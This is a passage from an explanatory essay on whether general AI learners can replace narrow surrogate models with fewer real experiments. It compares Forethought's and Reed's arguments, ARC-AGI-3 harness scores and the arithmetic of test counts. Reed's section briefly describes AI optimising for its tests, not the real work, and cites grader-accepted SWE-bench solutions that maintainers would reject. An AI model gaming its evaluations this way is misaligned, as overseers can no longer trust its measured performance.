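| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems | Shots in which operators controlled the plasma better |
| Coverage | Skills or knowledge absent from the data | How to operate machines in a factory | Shots on a new machine |

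More data of one kind may not make up for a shortage of another. For example, more records of ordinary weather would not have helped the weather model whose training data included no strong tropical cyclones.

Forethought expects that AI will not cover most real-world jobs at first. In its scenario for overcoming this, AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve AI software inside a data centre. They eventually produce an algorithm that could learn a job from no more experience than a human needs.

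One objection is that an algorithm developed on computer tasks might fail in the physical world. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer well, even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train networks to master either game. Researchers developed the Transformer, the network design behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people can use it to understand string theory. AI developers could do better than evolution because they can measure transfer directly. They could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and a few physical ones, and keep revising it.

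AlphaZero gives only limited support to the idea that a general system would need fewer real tests. The same method learned both chess and Go, but it needed a huge number of games to learn each one, so a method can work in more than one field without learning quickly in any of them. Human learning is better evidence, because people do learn new fields from few examples, but it is only one case.

If Forethought is right, developers could also use the same algorithm to train narrow systems with fewer tests, just as AlphaZero's method produced one network for chess and another for Go. The generality would then lie in the process that makes the specialists, which is where Drexler locates it.

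Forethought does not expect this to be easy. When AI first matches human researchers, it will probably still need more data than they do, and will rely on millions of human explanations of existing techniques, but there will be no such explanations of the techniques it invents. Data will also be harder to improve once it is better than what the best human experts can produce. Forethought thinks these problems would slow the rapid phase of AI progress, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. It is less confident about the period before that phase, when a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

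### Reed's case for practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce an AI that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed thinks an AI improving itself in isolation would get better at its tests without getting better at the work the tests are meant to represent.

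He starts from the claim that current AI becomes good at what it has a chance to practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, which describes one engineer spending a week correcting a single failure seen in a leading model. If training on such environments produced broad ability, he would expect AI companies to have demonstrated it by now.

Reed argues that for most tasks, companies have descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work. He compares training a language model on writing about other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion, which has plenty of advice online. A model can write convincingly about Dominion and still play it badly, because it learned to produce advice that looks good.

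Reed concludes that sample efficiency cannot solve the problem, because a learner that learns a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing if it has no relevant examples. He doubts that AI companies have data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He accepts that AI could already help people design better drones, but he does not accept that it could do the whole job without advice from the front line or without seeing its first prototypes crash.

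He has two objections to replacing this experience with simulation. First, researchers cannot tell whether an AI is improving at a skill without access to the real task. He says, for example, that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. His second objection is more speculative. Customers reveal what they want by choosing, so some information about a product does not exist for a simulator to use until the product is on sale.

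Reed warns that he states his claims boldly and often flippantly. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that broad ability might appear suddenly once a model has enough training data, and that companies could collect that data in the industries where AI is easiest to deploy. Reed does not rule this out. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, after slow and expensive work in the real economy.

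### What they disagree about

Reed is right that even an efficient learner needs real data to learn real work, and Forethought agrees. In its scenario, companies collect the data after they have the algorithm. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would record more than 300 years of experience per job.

The main disagreement is over whether anyone could develop the algorithm mostly on computer tasks. Reed doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems. Forethought thinks digital tasks are varied enough. If a method developed on programming and mathematics also quickly learned to play World of Warcraft and use specialist accounting software, Forethought would take this as strong evidence that it would work on physical tasks. Researchers could test this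 by making no further changes to such a method, giving it a few trials on physical problems it was not developed for, and comparing its results with those of a narrow program given the same number of trials.

Neither argument fits engineering well. Reed's point about markets does not apply to a plasma, which follows physical laws that already hold before anyone runs the experiment. Forethought's plan to record people at work would not help much with a new reactor either, because recordings from a fusion laboratory would show what physicists do but would not add any experimental runs.

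### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how well an AI learns from few trials, but only in computer games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the AI receives no instructions and has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to win. People can solve all the games.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the AI takes and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. The score cannot exceed 100%. If the person takes 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The count includes only actions that change the game, so the AI can calculate for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

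Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model remembers between actions. The results below come from ARC Prize and from The Decoder's launch report and two later articles, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at launch | ARC Prize's official harness | 0.37% |
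| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's official harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own harness | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's official harness | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A system that cannot remember what it has already worked out will waste trials, whether or not it is general. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised older material when it became too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The title describes a tripling, but the two scores in the table differ almost fivefold, so they may not come from the same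 set of games. For Astra, the Standard harness carried forward notes the model chose to keep, and the Provider Adapter also preserved its reasoning.

These scores are good evidence that a general model can learn an unfamiliar game in few actions. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ARC Prize later revised five of its figures, so details like these are less certain than the two main scores. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported a score of 100% for a later version in November. That would be much higher than Astra's score in the Standard harness, but only negligibly higher than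 its score in the Provider Adapter.

Extra computation also reduced the number of trials Astra needed. In the Standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. At maximum effort it reasoned more per action but finished the games in fewer actions, so the total cost fell from $48,090 to $26,098. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan. Engineers would make the same trade wherever a test costs much more than the reasoning that could replace it.

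Other results support Reed's emphasis on practice. Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved over its predecessor much less on Witness, a private benchmark, than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on a particular type of game, though he cannot tell what data Anthropic used.

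A system made for one kind of puzzle can also learn from few examples. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark, the system must infer a visual puzzle's rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best score in the 2025 competition as 24%. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The largest general models evidently weren't needed to learn each new puzzle quickly, at least when people had prepared the system for that type of puzzle.

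Laboratory experiments are harder than these games because measurements include random error. In a deterministic game, one trial shows exactly what an action does in that situation. If the error in a laboratory measurement has a standard deviation of 4 units, it takes 16 measurements to reduce the standard deviation of the average to 1 (4/√16). A general system might choose more informative experiments, but its measurements would have the same random error.

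General models chose real experiments in the Virtual Lab and Robin, but neither project measured how many tests a narrow program would have needed. Researchers could make that comparison in an automated laboratory such as PoLARIS by giving a general model and the existing program the same number of experiments, then repeating the comparison with an unfamiliar material. The second comparison would matter more, because people had already adapted the program to the first material.

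### When a surrogate repays its training

Even if a general system needs fewer tests to solve a new problem, a surrogate may need fewer in total when engineers can use it many times. In an invented example, a surrogate needs 10,000 tests to train and then 20 for each problem, while a general learner needs 200 for each problem and no special training. For n similar problems, the surrogate needs 10,000 + 20n tests and the general learner needs 200n, so the surrogate needs fewer in total once there are at least 56 problems.

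| Similar problems | Tests with the surrogate | Tests with the general learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,020 | 200 |
| 10 | 10,200 | 2,000 |
| 55 | 11,100 | 11,000 |
| 56 | 11,120 | 11,200 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 200,000 |

The surrogate saves 180 tests on each problem, so it makes up for its 10,000 training tests after 10,000/180 ≈ 55.6 problems and needs fewer tests overall from the 56th on. A team that wants one working reactor would do far better with the general learner, while a company that designs a thousand similar magnets would do better with the surrogate.

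The surrogate loses this advantage if the problems are too different for one surrogate to cover. With 100 similar problems, it needs 12,000 tests and the general learner needs 20,000. If the problems fall into two groups of 50 that need separate surrogates, the surrogates need 22,000 tests, more than the general learner. With ten groups of ten, they need 102,000. If adapting an existing surrogate to a new group took only 2,000 tests, it would need fewer tests than the general learner for groups of at least 12 problems.

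Combining a surrogate with a general learner can take fewer tests than using either alone. Suppose 80 problems are similar and another 20 are each unlike any other. A surrogate for the 80 needs 11,600 tests and the general learner needs 4,000 for the rest, or 15,600 in total. The general learner alone would need 20,000, and surrogates alone, with a separate one for each unusual problem, would need 212,000.

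The result depends on how many tests the general learner needs. If it needed only 50 per problem, the surrogate would not require fewer tests overall, including those used for training, until the 334th problem. If it needed 20 or fewer, the surrogate would never require fewer. The progress Forethought expects would therefore make surrogates less worthwhile, unless it also reduced the 10,000 tests needed to train them.

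When somebody has already run the tests needed for training, as with the protein archive or DIII-D's recorded shots, a surrogate can save tests starting with the first problem. A new kind of reactor has no such archive, and its first designers may never have 56 similar problems to solve.
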